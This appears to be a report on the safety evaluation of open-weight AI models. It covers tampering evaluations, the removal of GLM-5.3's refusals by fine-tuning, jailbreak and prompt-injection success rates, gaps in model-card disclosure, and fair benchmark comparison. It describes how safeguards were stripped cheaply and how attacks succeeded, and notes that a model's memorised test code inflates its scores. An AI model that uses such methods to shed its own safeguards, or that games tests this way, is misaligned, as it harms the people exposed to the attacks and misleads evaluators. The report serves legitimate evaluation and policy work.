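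Supporting the second premise requires tampering evaluations of both the new model and its comparators, and such evaluations are rare. OpenAI modified only its own model and gave it web access that most of the comparators lacked. This made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals, so the comparison was stricter than it needed to be. Meta's approach is riskier because two models with equal scores as released might differ greatly after modification, particularly if one scored poorly because it did not use its full capabilities.

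Testing the comparison models too lightly can also hide how dangerous they are. If nobody knows what Kimi K2 could do after a million dollars of further training, it might already be dangerous, and finding that gpt-oss adds little to it would not show that the overall risk is low.

The third premise does not account for cost and convenience. CWM has 32 billion parameters and Qwen3-Coder has 480 billion, so at the same precision CWM needs about one-fifteenth of the memory. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b runs on a single 80-gigabyte processor. A small model that is only as capable as a large one still makes that capability available to more people. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they considered only test scores, not how easy each model is to run or modify.

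The fourth premise causes trouble when every developer applies it, because each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose the best available model scores *B* on a test of dangerous capability, and developers accept a new model that scores up to *d* points higher. After *n* releases, the best score could be *B* + *nd*. With *d* = 4, five releases could add 20 points, though each developer could truthfully say that its model added only four.

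The baseline changed even during OpenAI's study. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out partway through, and OpenAI cites them as confirmation that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. NIST reports that in cybersecurity, Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model as of June 2026. Wallace and colleagues foresaw the problem of a rising baseline and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as risk relative to existing models, so that a series of small increases doesn't add up to a dangerous model. OpenAI's "High" threshold is an absolute limit that stays the same when competitors release better models.

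### GLM-5.3

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, after training it to find software vulnerabilities. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, higher than two leading American models. Z.AI held back the weights for about two weeks for safety checks, and Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI, who believed no Chinese company had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Z.AI also said it would limit the most sensitive cyber functions to verified users. But it then published the weights under the MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so it can't enforce that limit on copies that run elsewhere.

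Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3 on 29 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the model can build complete cyberattack tools without human help and that its weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious hackers can do. As released, GLM-5.3 refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. After Anthropic modified the weights, GLM-5.3's refusal rate fell to 6%, and that of a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, fell to 14%.

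ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ* reports that the modified model refused about 3% of requests on JailbreakBench, 2% on HarmBench and 12% on StrongREJECT, an average of about 6%. The model did as well as the original on science questions and lost only a few per cent on some cyber tests. The modification took about 2,200 hours of processor time and cost about $4,400, less than a two-hundredth of the budget OpenAI assumed for its hypothetical attacker, although that attacker was also trying to make the model more capable.

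Fasano and colleagues also report that attackers could get past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, depending on the method. ITmedia warns against reading this as a 100% failure rate for the released model. Two methods that left the weights unchanged succeeded 64% and 92% of the time, and only the modified model complied every time. None of the methods worked against Claude with its safeguards on, but outsiders can't modify Claude's weights.

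For hacking, an attacker may not need to modify the model. The security company Irregular tested the released version of GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios in simulated networks. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for any open-weight model. CAISI (2026) had already found that the safeguards of the earlier GLM-5.2 allowed it to help develop exploits. A good refusal score on questions like those in HarmBench doesn't mean that a model will refuse to carry out an attack step by step.

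Anthropic compared GLM-5.3's hacking ability with that of Claude Mythos Preview, which it had given only to selected defenders. On ExploitBench, which uses flaws in part of the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. The difference is 1.5 percentage points, and the margin of error would be about 4.6 points even if the attempts were independent. The attempts almost certainly weren't independent, because *GLM-5.3*, Z.AI's model card, lists only 41 ExploitBench tasks, which suggests ten attempts at each.

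On 100 tasks from an internal Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4% and Mythos Preview at 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 failed them all. The difference between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 is fairly weak evidence of progress, because if two equally good models differ on only four tasks, one of them will succeed at all four by luck one time in eight.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings. It sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, and Tom's Hardware notes that the company was considering a stock market listing and campaigning for regulation at the time. The article includes no reply from Z.AI. Other evidence supports the claim about hacking ability. Fasano and colleagues cite a 17 September assessment in which CAISI ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model, and Z.AI itself advertised high cyber scores. The 6% refusal rate comes from Anthropic alone,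 but it is consistent with OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss.

Tom's Hardware also doubts that ordinary criminals could afford to use the modified model. It estimates that running the full version on eight rented processors would cost about $30 an hour, so producing 100 million tokens would take eleven and a half days and cost $8,422. The estimate assumes that the processors generate one stream of text at a time, but such hardware normally handles many at once. A few thousand dollars is also not much for an organised criminal group. The smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, is far cheaper. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that it combined two known flaws into a working exploit in eight hours. This took 20 minutes of a person's attention and cost $20.40 at Z.AI's prices.

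A better reason for caution about the capability scores is that GLM-5.3 may remember the code it is tested on. Irregular also tested whether the model could find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. In roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training. Sometimes this only confirmed a flaw it had already found, but such a test can still overstate how well a model would do on unfamiliar software. Memory can't fully explain GLM-5.3's ability to find flaws, though, because it helped Anthropic's researchers find previously unknown ones in a browser.

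The marginal risk of GLM-5.3 depends on which models it is compared with. It added nothing to what Mythos Preview could already do, but most attackers had no access to Mythos Preview. Tom's Hardware reports that Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which anyone could download, had success rates of 0% "by the same measures". Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that defenders can use GLM-5.3 too, and defenders benefit most if they can fix flaws before attackers find them. The next developer with a model this good at hacking will be able to argue that releasing it adds little risk, because GLM-5.3 is already available.

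## What open-weight model cards leave out

A developer arguing that its release adds little risk needs safety results for the models people can already download. Model cards are the obvious place to look, but when a card has no safety results, readers can't tell whether the model's developer never ran the tests, kept the results private or published them elsewhere. Even published results can lack the test conditions or comparators readers need to interpret them.

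### Five gaps that look alike

Some results are missing because the developer never ran the test, and a careful developer says so. Meta acknowledged that it had not tried malicious fine-tuning on Code World Model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is more specific about the limits of a biological risk study. Ten people in the study used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot. The study had no laboratory stage, so according to the report it did not measure hands-on skill, troubleshooting, access to materials or whether the protocols would work. In open-weight cards, Chae and colleagues frequently found only a general warning, such as "may generate harmful content", with no account of what the developer tested or how the model failed.

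Outsiders can't tell whether a developer skipped a test or withheld its result unless other numbers in the card show that the result exists. Microsoft, for example, must have had MAI-DS-R1's blocked-topic results for each language, but it published only the total. The difference matters because a lack of money could explain why a developer skipped a test, but not why it withheld a result it had already paid for.

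Other results appear outside the model card. OpenAI published its fine-tuning study of gpt-oss as a separate paper, and DeepSeek's safety report on R1 appeared eight months after the weights. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July, but left further detail on its evaluations for a later technical report, according to SemiAnalysis. Results in the card can also be in an awkward form. The card for GLM-5.3-Flash shows its benchmark scores in a graph, and a Hugging Face contributor proposed adding them as data in *Add evaluation results*.

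Sometimes a card gives the result without the test conditions. NVIDIA publishes its own card for Kimi K3, which lists a score of 93.5 on GPQA Diamond, a science test. NVIDIA enters "Undisclosed" for the collection, labelling and properties of the test data. The questions are public, but those entries don't help anyone who wants to repeat the test.

A model card can also leave out the rule for interpreting a score. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss-120b was below its "High" danger level, but METR (2025), one of the outside reviewers, notes that OpenAI has not published clear criteria for "High", such as which groups of experts a model would have to outperform. OpenAI told the reviewers that it uses "a holistic process" that considers test results, threat models, safeguards and more. Readers therefore cannot tell from the reported scores how close the model came to "High".

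Finally, a card can report a result without giving other models' scores for comparison. NVIDIA's table lists scores only for Kimi K3. The developer's own card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, also includes five other models. On GPQA Diamond, it lists 94.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 93.5 for GPT-5.5, 92.6 for Claude Fable 5, 91.2 for GLM-5.2 and 91.0 for Claude Opus 4.8. Kimi K3's score of 93.5 is ordinary in this group, but a reader couldn't tell that from NVIDIA's table. Comparisons matter even more for refusal results, which have no obvious pass mark.

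Comparisons between models can also mislead readers who see only averages. In the Beam study, participants using Kimi K3 averaged 6.6 on a biological task, and those using Beam averaged 0.4. But one Kimi K3 user scored 56, and the other nine averaged about 1.1. The report discloses the outlier and claims only a "slight" safety advantage for Beam, the most that a study of 20 people could support.

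### What three surveys found

Casper and colleagues examined the technical reports and model cards of ten model families. They started with organisations that had released foundation models in 2025, ranked them by total downloads on Hugging Face as of 15 October 2025, and took the most-downloaded model from each of the top ten. For each family, they recorded how much the documents said about five safeguards that are particularly relevant to open weights:

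| Safeguard | Families that mention it, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Selecting or filtering training data for safety | 6 |
| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 |
| Tampering evaluations | 1 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 |
| Tracing copies and modified versions | 0 |

Only gpt-oss has tampering evaluations. Six families mention training data: gpt-oss, Qwen3, Gemma 3, Nemotron-Nano, Phi-4 and Granite 3.3. The Granite report has a whole section on the subject, while the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 documents have one to three sentences. Some of the six describe later safety training instead of filtering the original text, although filtering may withstand tampering better. The documents for DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.5, EXAONE-Deep and LLaDA mention none of the five safeguards.

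This survey measures how much developers wrote, not the quality of their work. Casper and colleagues stress that "no mention" does not mean a developer did nothing. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) makes the stronger claim that the released weights of Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma and Grok 1 have no tamper-resistant safeguards.

Casper and colleagues also left out ordinary refusal tests, because these apply to closed models as well. DeepSeek's safety report on R1, including its jailbreak results, would therefore not fill any of the blanks in R1's row. The survey can't show how many developers publish an attack success rate, and it is already out of date on staged release. Z.AI's documents for GLM-4.5 did not mention the practice, but in August 2026 the company let vetted partners test GLM-5.3 before it published the weights.

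Chae and colleagues studied many more models in less depth. They took the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026 and searched their cards for words associated with a list of AI risks from NIST. They found the following:

| What the model has | Models, out of 500 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A model card | 498 | 99.6% |
| An explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
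| An acceptable use policy (a list of forbidden uses) | 106 | 21.2% |

Words about information security appeared in 288 cards, words about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers in 256, and words about harmful bias in 183. These counts don't measure testing, since a card that says "we have not tested this model for biological risks" could be included in the 256.

Chae and colleagues counted use policies for 106 models, or 21.2% of their sample. They did not count Alibaba's usage policy for its Qwen models because neither the cards nor the licences refer to it. Counting it would add 96 models (19.2% of the sample) and raise the total to 202, or 40.4%. Leaving it out was reasonable in a study of model cards, because someone who reads only the card won't learn that the policy exists. But the 21.2% figure understates the share of models whose developers have a policy.

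The large number of Qwen models also means that the 500 cards don't represent 500 independent decisions about what to disclose. Chae and colleagues compared the wording of the cards and found that those from the same developer tended to resemble each other. Meta's and Google's cards contained many safety-related words, while Alibaba's contained few. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in the number of such words (*R*² < 0.01), but every model in the sample was popular, so the study doesn't show whether obscure models have worse cards.

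A model whose card contains more safety language isn't necessarily safer. On AIR-Bench, Alibaba's Qwen3 235B scored as safer than Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, even though Meta's cards use more safety language. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends reporting documentation and measured behaviour separately, which would keep readers from mistaking one for the other.

Chae and colleagues identify another gap that a search for safety terms would miss. Developers often train a model on text or feedback from other models but rarely disclose this in a standard form. A company that wants to know whether a model might have picked up another model's refusals or political slant may therefore lack the information to tell.

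In the most recent survey, *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (RAND, 2026), Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues cover 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. They argue that developers mostly use evaluation practices designed for closed models, which don't account for the particular risks of open weights. They propose "proportional evaluation" approaches and find that only one family fulfils the four labelled PE1 to PE4, while most fulfil none of them.

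Paskov and colleagues published their proposal in May 2026, after every model in the sample had come out, so their result shows how far common practice was from their recommendations. It doesn't show how many developers broke a rule they had accepted. Casper is one of the four authors, so this survey confirms his earlier one less strongly than a study by a separate team would.

### Recent releases

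Developers of more recent models have made very different choices about what to test and which comparators to use. The fullest safety comparison is in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a November report on a family of six models with between 0.9 billion and 375 billion parameters. The table lists some of the results that developers published for four releases, with Code World Model from the previous section included for comparison:

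| Model | Date of document | Results include | Comparators include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code World Model | May 2026 | hacking and biology | Qwen3-Coder, Llama 4 Maverick, gpt-oss-120b |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | reasoning and knowledge, coding, agent tasks, images | Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, GLM-5.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | coding, agent tasks, finding and exploiting software flaws | GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 |
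| K2-Horizon | November 2026 | safety in conversation and in agent tasks | K2-V2, Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 |

(In an agent task, the model does something through software, such as using a browser or editing files, instead of only writing an answer.)

NVIDIA's card lists four categories for Kimi K3, and none of them measures whether the model refuses harmful requests. In its launch post, Moonshot AI concedes that Kimi K3's overall performance still trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the company did not choose its comparators to flatter the model.

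Other developers have tested Kimi K3's safety to compare it with their own models. K2-Horizon's developers gave Kimi K3 the same 88 English-language safety tasks as their own models, and GPT-5.6 Terra graded 16,458 answers per model. They also ran Kimi K3 on 311 agent tasks, which included openly malicious requests, harmful instructions hidden in material the agent reads, and requests that escalate over several rounds. Some of these tasks were harmless, which can expose an agent that is safe only because it does nothing. The Beam study adds a little evidence about biology. Someone who read only Moonshot's card would have no reason to look in either report.

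The conversation tests average about 187 answers per task, so the margin of error on a typical task is up to about 7 percentage points. A small difference between two models on a single task therefore means little. The tests are also all in English, which is a significant limit because other models' results varied so much between languages.

Some of GLM-5.3's capability results are also evidence of danger, since the model's skill at finding software vulnerabilities led Z.AI to delay releasing the weights. SemiAnalysis notes that the published scores come from Z.AI's own blog and that Z.AI ran the comparisons itself. Z.AI reports that GLM-5.3 scored 28.3 on Terminal-Bench 3.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, up from 4.6 for GLM-5.2.

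Z.AI achieved GLM-5.3's gains in coding and agent work solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Anyone could already download GLM-5.2, so another well-resourced group could have attempted something similar, although few outside groups would have Z.AI's data and expertise. The scores in GLM-5.2's card described the model as released and greatly understated what it could do after further training, which a tampering evaluation is meant to reveal.

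Outside testing also showed how GLM-5.2 handles dangerous requests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI, a non-profit, gave the model tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology, and it refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark with it. SaferAI put GLM-5.2's capabilities in these two areas only a few months behind those of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so capability scores alone would not have shown the largest difference between the models.

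### Why developers leave results out

Casper and colleagues suggest three explanations for the blanks in their survey. Developers may not use the safeguards, may use them without documenting them, or may lack methods that work. The lack of working methods probably explains why nobody reported training a model to resist tampering. Researchers who develop such defences often report that the defences withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of hostile examples, but when other teams have tested them, even the best have lasted only several hundred training steps. The lack of working methods doesn't explain missing tests, because a developer can measure how well a model resists tampering even if it has no defence.

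Cost explains some missing tests better than others. A refusal benchmark requires sending a few hundred or a few thousand prompts to a model the developer is already running. A tampering evaluation can be expensive if the tester imitates an attacker with a million dollars, as OpenAI did. But Anthropic removed most of GLM-5.3's refusals for about $4,400, and Casper and colleagues say that some attacks may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. The result depends on the training data, the method and the length of the training. Trying every combination would be far too expensive, and developers have no standard procedure for deciding how much testing is enough. That could reasonably deter a university group, but a company that can train Kimi K3, with its 2.8 trillion parameters, can afford a basic test.

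Writing up results also takes effort. Chae and colleagues, who propose a standard safety template, consider the objection that mandatory disclosures burden their writers and can crowd out more useful information. They reply that this objection mainly applies to consumer notices such as nutrition labels, whereas people who build on open-weight models have the expertise to use the information. This addresses whether anyone would benefit from the disclosures, but does less to address the burden on small developers.

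The release dates are consistent with developers rushing. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights within 11 days of the announcement, and DeepSeek's safety report on R1 came long after millions of people could have used the model. Z.AI's two-week delay for GLM-5.3 attracted attention because it was unusual. These cases show that developers will release a model before publishing everything about it, but they don't show that a lack of time is the reason.

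Competition may lead developers to focus on capability. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) judges that Chinese open-weight developers focus slightly more on benchmark scores than comparable closed developers in the United States. This is an observer's opinion, and such a slight difference wouldn't explain an empty safety section. Competition could also encourage disclosure. In Ubicloud's tests, Kimi K2.6 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra scored within 1.4 points of Claude on well-known safety benchmarks, and their developers could advertise those results as readily as a good mathematics score.

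Users may not ask for safety results. If they chose models partly for their safety documentation, we might expect the most-downloaded models to have fuller cards, but Chae and colleagues found no such pattern. Download counts are a poor measure of what people want, though, because an automated system that fetches the same model every day counts many times, while a hospital that studies the documents for months may count once. Some users want fewer refusals. In a post titled *Safety Maxxed to oblivion* on GLM-5.3's Hugging Face page, GrizzlyBear5678 complained of sometimes being unable to get anything done. One complaint is weak evidence about users in general, and this one supports publishing more, since the user could have learned about the problem from an over-refusal rate in the card.

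Some developers supply safeguards as separate filter models. Casper and colleagues name Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, IBM's Granite Guardian and NVIDIA's NemoGuard, but did not count them in their survey. The survey provides no evidence that developers leave out how a model behaves alone because they expect customers to use a filter. All three companies' models were among the six whose documents mentioned data curation, rather than the four whose documents mentioned nothing. Ten model families are too few, though, to rule this explanation out.

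Relying on filters would not justify leaving out the model's own results, because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filter. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* argues that companies should report safety results both before and after they apply safeguards, since results without safeguards reveal dangerous capabilities and results with them show whether the safeguards hold up under attack. DeepSeek did something similar when it tested R1 with and without its service's filter, and the results differed so much that either set alone would have badly misled readers.

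Developers can also leave the testing to others. The open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* argues that open weights let a broad community examine models, find vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. Outsiders have tested Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, but most outsiders can start only after the release, when nobody can recall the weights. Casper and colleagues say that some major open-weight developers use legal terms or technical obstacles that hinder good-faith safety testing, and don't consistently promise to protect researchers from legal action.

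A developer might also consider refusal results pointless because anyone can remove the refusals. MacCarthy (2026) describes this as a common argument against government safety reviews of open models in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. He rejects it because fine-tuning can remove a closed model's safeguards too, and because the possibility of removal doesn't justify leaving safeguards out. His comparison understates the difference between open and closed models, since a closed model's developer can inspect the fine-tuning data and cancel the customer's account. Even if the argument were right, it wouldn't excuse leaving out tests of what the model can do once the refusals are gone.

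## Fair comparison and independent testing

When a developer leaves out a result, or readers doubt one, readers can look for a test by someone else. They may find two different scores for the same model. The testers may have used different questions, run the model differently or tested different versions of it, or one of them may have exaggerated.

### What has to match

Two models' scores are comparable if the tester gave both models the same questions in the same language, with the same surrounding software, amount of reasoning, tools, number of attempts and judge. The tester must also have tested the same part of each system, either the weights alone or the company's whole service.

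The software matters most in agent tasks, where the tester runs the model inside a program, called a scaffold, that shows it files, carries out its commands and stops it when it has used up its budget. In *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (May 2026), NIST's CAISI warns that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of programming problems, tend to be lower than other testers'. It suspects that differences in scaffold, system prompt and token budget are the cause, so a developer that reports a higher score hasn't necessarily cheated. CAISI also combines results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, differently from the official method, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the official ones.

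Reasoning effort is hard to equalise across models. DeepSeek lets users of V4.1 Flash set it to any whole number from 1 to 100, so a score for that model means little without the setting. CAISI ran GPT-5.5 at "xhigh" and DeepSeek V4 Pro at "max", but each company chose its own labels, and the two settings may not produce the same amount of reasoning.

A model can look much safer or less safe depending on how many attempts an attacker gets. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, tests models for prompt injection, in which attackers try to hijack a model by hiding instructions in material it reads. iAfrica reports that attacks on NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded within 15 attempts 94.3% of the time. In a public competition that Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* also covers, 11.4% of individual attempts against the same model succeeded. The tests differ, but accounting for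 the number of attempts brings their results closer. If each attempt had an independent 11.4% chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed 1 − (1 − 0.114)¹⁵ of the time, or about 84%.

The largest mismatch arises when one model is tested from its weights and another through its company's service, which may include filters. DeepSeek's filter, for example, cut R1's unsafe rate under jailbreaks from 85.9% to 4.3%. When CAISI tested DeepSeek's models in 2025, it ran the weights itself, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*. It must have used GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 through their companies' services, because their weights can't be downloaded. NIST announced that agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. That result is useful to someone choosing between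 the products, but it is weaker evidence about how well each company trained its model, since filters may account for part of the difference. The fairest comparison would be with OpenAI's gpt-oss, the only American model in the test with downloadable weights, but the announcement combines the American results.

Refusals can also distort a capability comparison. If SaferAI had scored Claude Opus 4.7 on the hacking benchmark that the model's refusals interrupted, the score would have reflected its willingness to do the tasks more than its hacking skill.

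Identical conditions aren't always fair, because a model may do worse in a tester's scaffold than in the one its developer designed for it. But if each developer chooses its own scaffold, readers can't tell how much of a score is due to the model and how much to the scaffold. CAISI compromised by using DeepSeek's recommended temperature, system prompt and other settings but giving every model the same scaffold and token budgets. Vals AI (2026), a company that runs its own benchmarks, lists the provider, temperature, output limit, reasoning effort and margins of error with its results. Developers and other testers could easily do the same.

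### How correct scores can mislead

A developer can mislead readers by its choice of which models to compare, even if every score in the table is right. In September 2026, Vals AI gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash an overall score of 57.86%, with a margin of 1.16 points. It ranked first among open-weight models on the index and 15th among all 56 models. It would therefore have come first in a table of open-weight models but might have come last in a table of leading closed models. Its lead over the next open-weight model, Kimi K3, was less than a point, which is within the margin. Its rank on individual benchmarks varied from first of 34 models to seventh of nine.

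DeepSeek's card for V4 Pro 0813, the August 2026 version of its largest model, calls it "broadly competitive with the strongest proprietary models available". The copy of the card in FriendliAI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* compares it with seven other models: three from DeepSeek, two from other Chinese companies, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. None is from OpenAI, although Moonshot had already included GPT-5.6 Sol in its table for Kimi K3 in July. DeepSeek's table therefore can't support a claim about the strongest proprietary models in general, though the omission may have an innocent explanation. DeepSeek also labels the Fable 5 column "w/ fallback", which suggests that another model answered some of the questions.

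Price comparisons have the same weakness. In 2025, NIST reported that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. For V4 Pro, CAISI excluded American models that performed much worse or cost much more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% less to 41% more. CAISI counted only the tasks that both models solved, so the result doesn't include money spent on tasks that either model failed.

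A model's ranking can depend on the test. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, Gemini 3 Pro led on nearly all general capability benchmarks in late 2025 but trailed other leading models on safety, where Claude Opus 4.5 came first. Results also vary between safety tests. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) found GPT-5.2 consistently strong, while other models' results depended on whether the test used standard benchmarks, deliberate attacks, several languages or regulatory rules. All the models did much worse under attack. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* describes a benchmark that applies the same criteria to a system before and during an attack, so different grading criteria can't explain a change in score.

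Testing models under matching conditions doesn't make up for a poor benchmark. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found significant technical and conceptual flaws. They recommend that testers work out what a benchmark can't measure and connect its scores to real-world risks.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro: two months behind or eight?

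DeepSeek's technical report on V4 Pro indicated that the model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were roughly two months old. CAISI tested it in April 2026 and found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. These are NIST's results for V4 Pro and two of the American models, in per cent except for the last row:

| Field | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
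|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| | PortBench | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| | GPQA Diamond | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 96 |
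| | SMT 2025 | 96 | 94 | 99 |
| **Overall** | estimated rating | 800 | 999 | 1,260 |

CAISI calculated the ratings with a method inspired by item response theory, which testing experts developed for exams. It treats each model as a student with a single ability *θ* and each task as a question with a single difficulty *δ*. The probability that the model solves the task is

*p* = 1/(1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*)).

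A computer then searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI converts the abilities to ratings on a scale where 200 extra points triple the odds of success. Opus 4.6 is rated 199 points above DeepSeek V4. On a task that DeepSeek V4 had a 50% chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would therefore have about a 75% chance and GPT-5.5 about 93%. To get the lag in months, CAISI plotted the ratings of leading American and Chinese models by release date and compared the two trends.

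Judging by the table, most of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of benchmarks. On the two science tests, the three mathematics tests and SWE-Bench Verified, DeepSeek V4 averages 87.8% and Opus 4.6 averages 87.2%. CAISI's own results on those six benchmarks therefore support DeepSeek's claim to be level with Opus 4.6. On the other three, none of which DeepSeek's report included, DeepSeek V4 averages 40.7% and Opus 4.6 averages 56.3%.

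CAISI gave each field equal weight, which makes the difference larger. Cybersecurity and abstract reasoning have only one benchmark each, and those two benchmarks and PortBench make up half of the total, although there are nine benchmarks. DeepSeek V4 is 4.8 points behind Opus 4.6 in a simple average of the nine scores, and 7.7 points behind when each field counts equally. Neither weighting is wrong, since a bank choosing a model to answer mathematics questions would want a different weighting from a government worried about hacking.

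Familiarity with the questions may also explain some of the pattern. PortBench, in which the model rewrites a program in another language, was not public, and the ARC-AGI-2 questions had circulated little, if at all. If DeepSeek's training data included text resembling the public tests, its scores on them would overstate its general ability. But Opus 4.6 could have had the same advantage. DeepSeek V4 might simply be worse at the PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 tasks, and the scores aren't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

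Differences in test conditions probably matter less for the question-and-answer tests. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published result on GPQA Diamond, so a basic error in running the model is unlikely. But GPQA needs no scaffold, so this check provides little evidence about the hacking and programming tests. CAISI also ran only some of the hacking challenges on DeepSeek V4 and estimated the 32% from those, so a fifth of the overall weight depends partly on the statistical method.

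CAISI's estimate of general capability is better than DeepSeek's because CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, which DeepSeek did not have to do. But the single rating does not show the most useful finding, that DeepSeek V4 was level with Opus 4.6 in mathematics and science and well behind it in hacking and abstract reasoning.

### Why another index shows a steady gap

CAISI's chart shows American models pulling further ahead of Chinese ones. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* contrasts it with the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, in which the gap has stayed fairly constant. The Decoder also suspects that CAISI has a political agenda.

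Using different tests could produce this difference without any bias. Artificial Analysis used a later version of the index for V4 Pro 0813, combining nine tests that include office work, command-line tasks and factual knowledge. This version doesn't include ARC-AGI-2, PortBench or CTF-Archive-Diamond, the three tests that lowered DeepSeek V4's rating.

The choice of scale also matters, because the same results can show a steady gap in percentages but a widening one in ratings. Suppose a Chinese model scores 50% and an American one 60%, and a year later their successors score 85% and 95%. The gap is ten percentage points both times, but the ratio of the odds of success rises from 1.5 to about 3.4, and the gap on CAISI's scale grows from roughly 70 points to more than 200. The effect is strong only near the top of the percentage scale, so it may explain little if the index's scores were near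 the middle.

The suspicion about CAISI's motives has some basis. NIST lists "the state of international AI competition" among the subjects CAISI must assess, and the president's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. But CAISI also published findings in DeepSeek's favour, which it could have left out if it only wanted to embarrass the company. These included the six results on which DeepSeek V4 matched Opus 4.6, and CAISI's finding that V4 was cheaper than its closest American equivalent on most tests.

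### Two Chinese safety evaluations of DeepSeek

CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro covers capability and cost but not refusals. Independent safety results for open-weight models were scarce until late 2026. In December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* criticised DeepSeek for releasing V3.2 without mentioning any safety tests. In July 2026, *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra*, which the cloud company Ubicloud commissioned from the firm Superagent, still said that dedicated independent studies of open-weight models "barely exist".

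DeepSeek commissioned an independent assessment from Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published in November, covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Concordia AI compared the model with its April predecessor and with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It tested the model through an API, with and without guardrails, which are extra protections outside the model. DeepSeek agreed the fee in advance and could not review, change or veto the findings.

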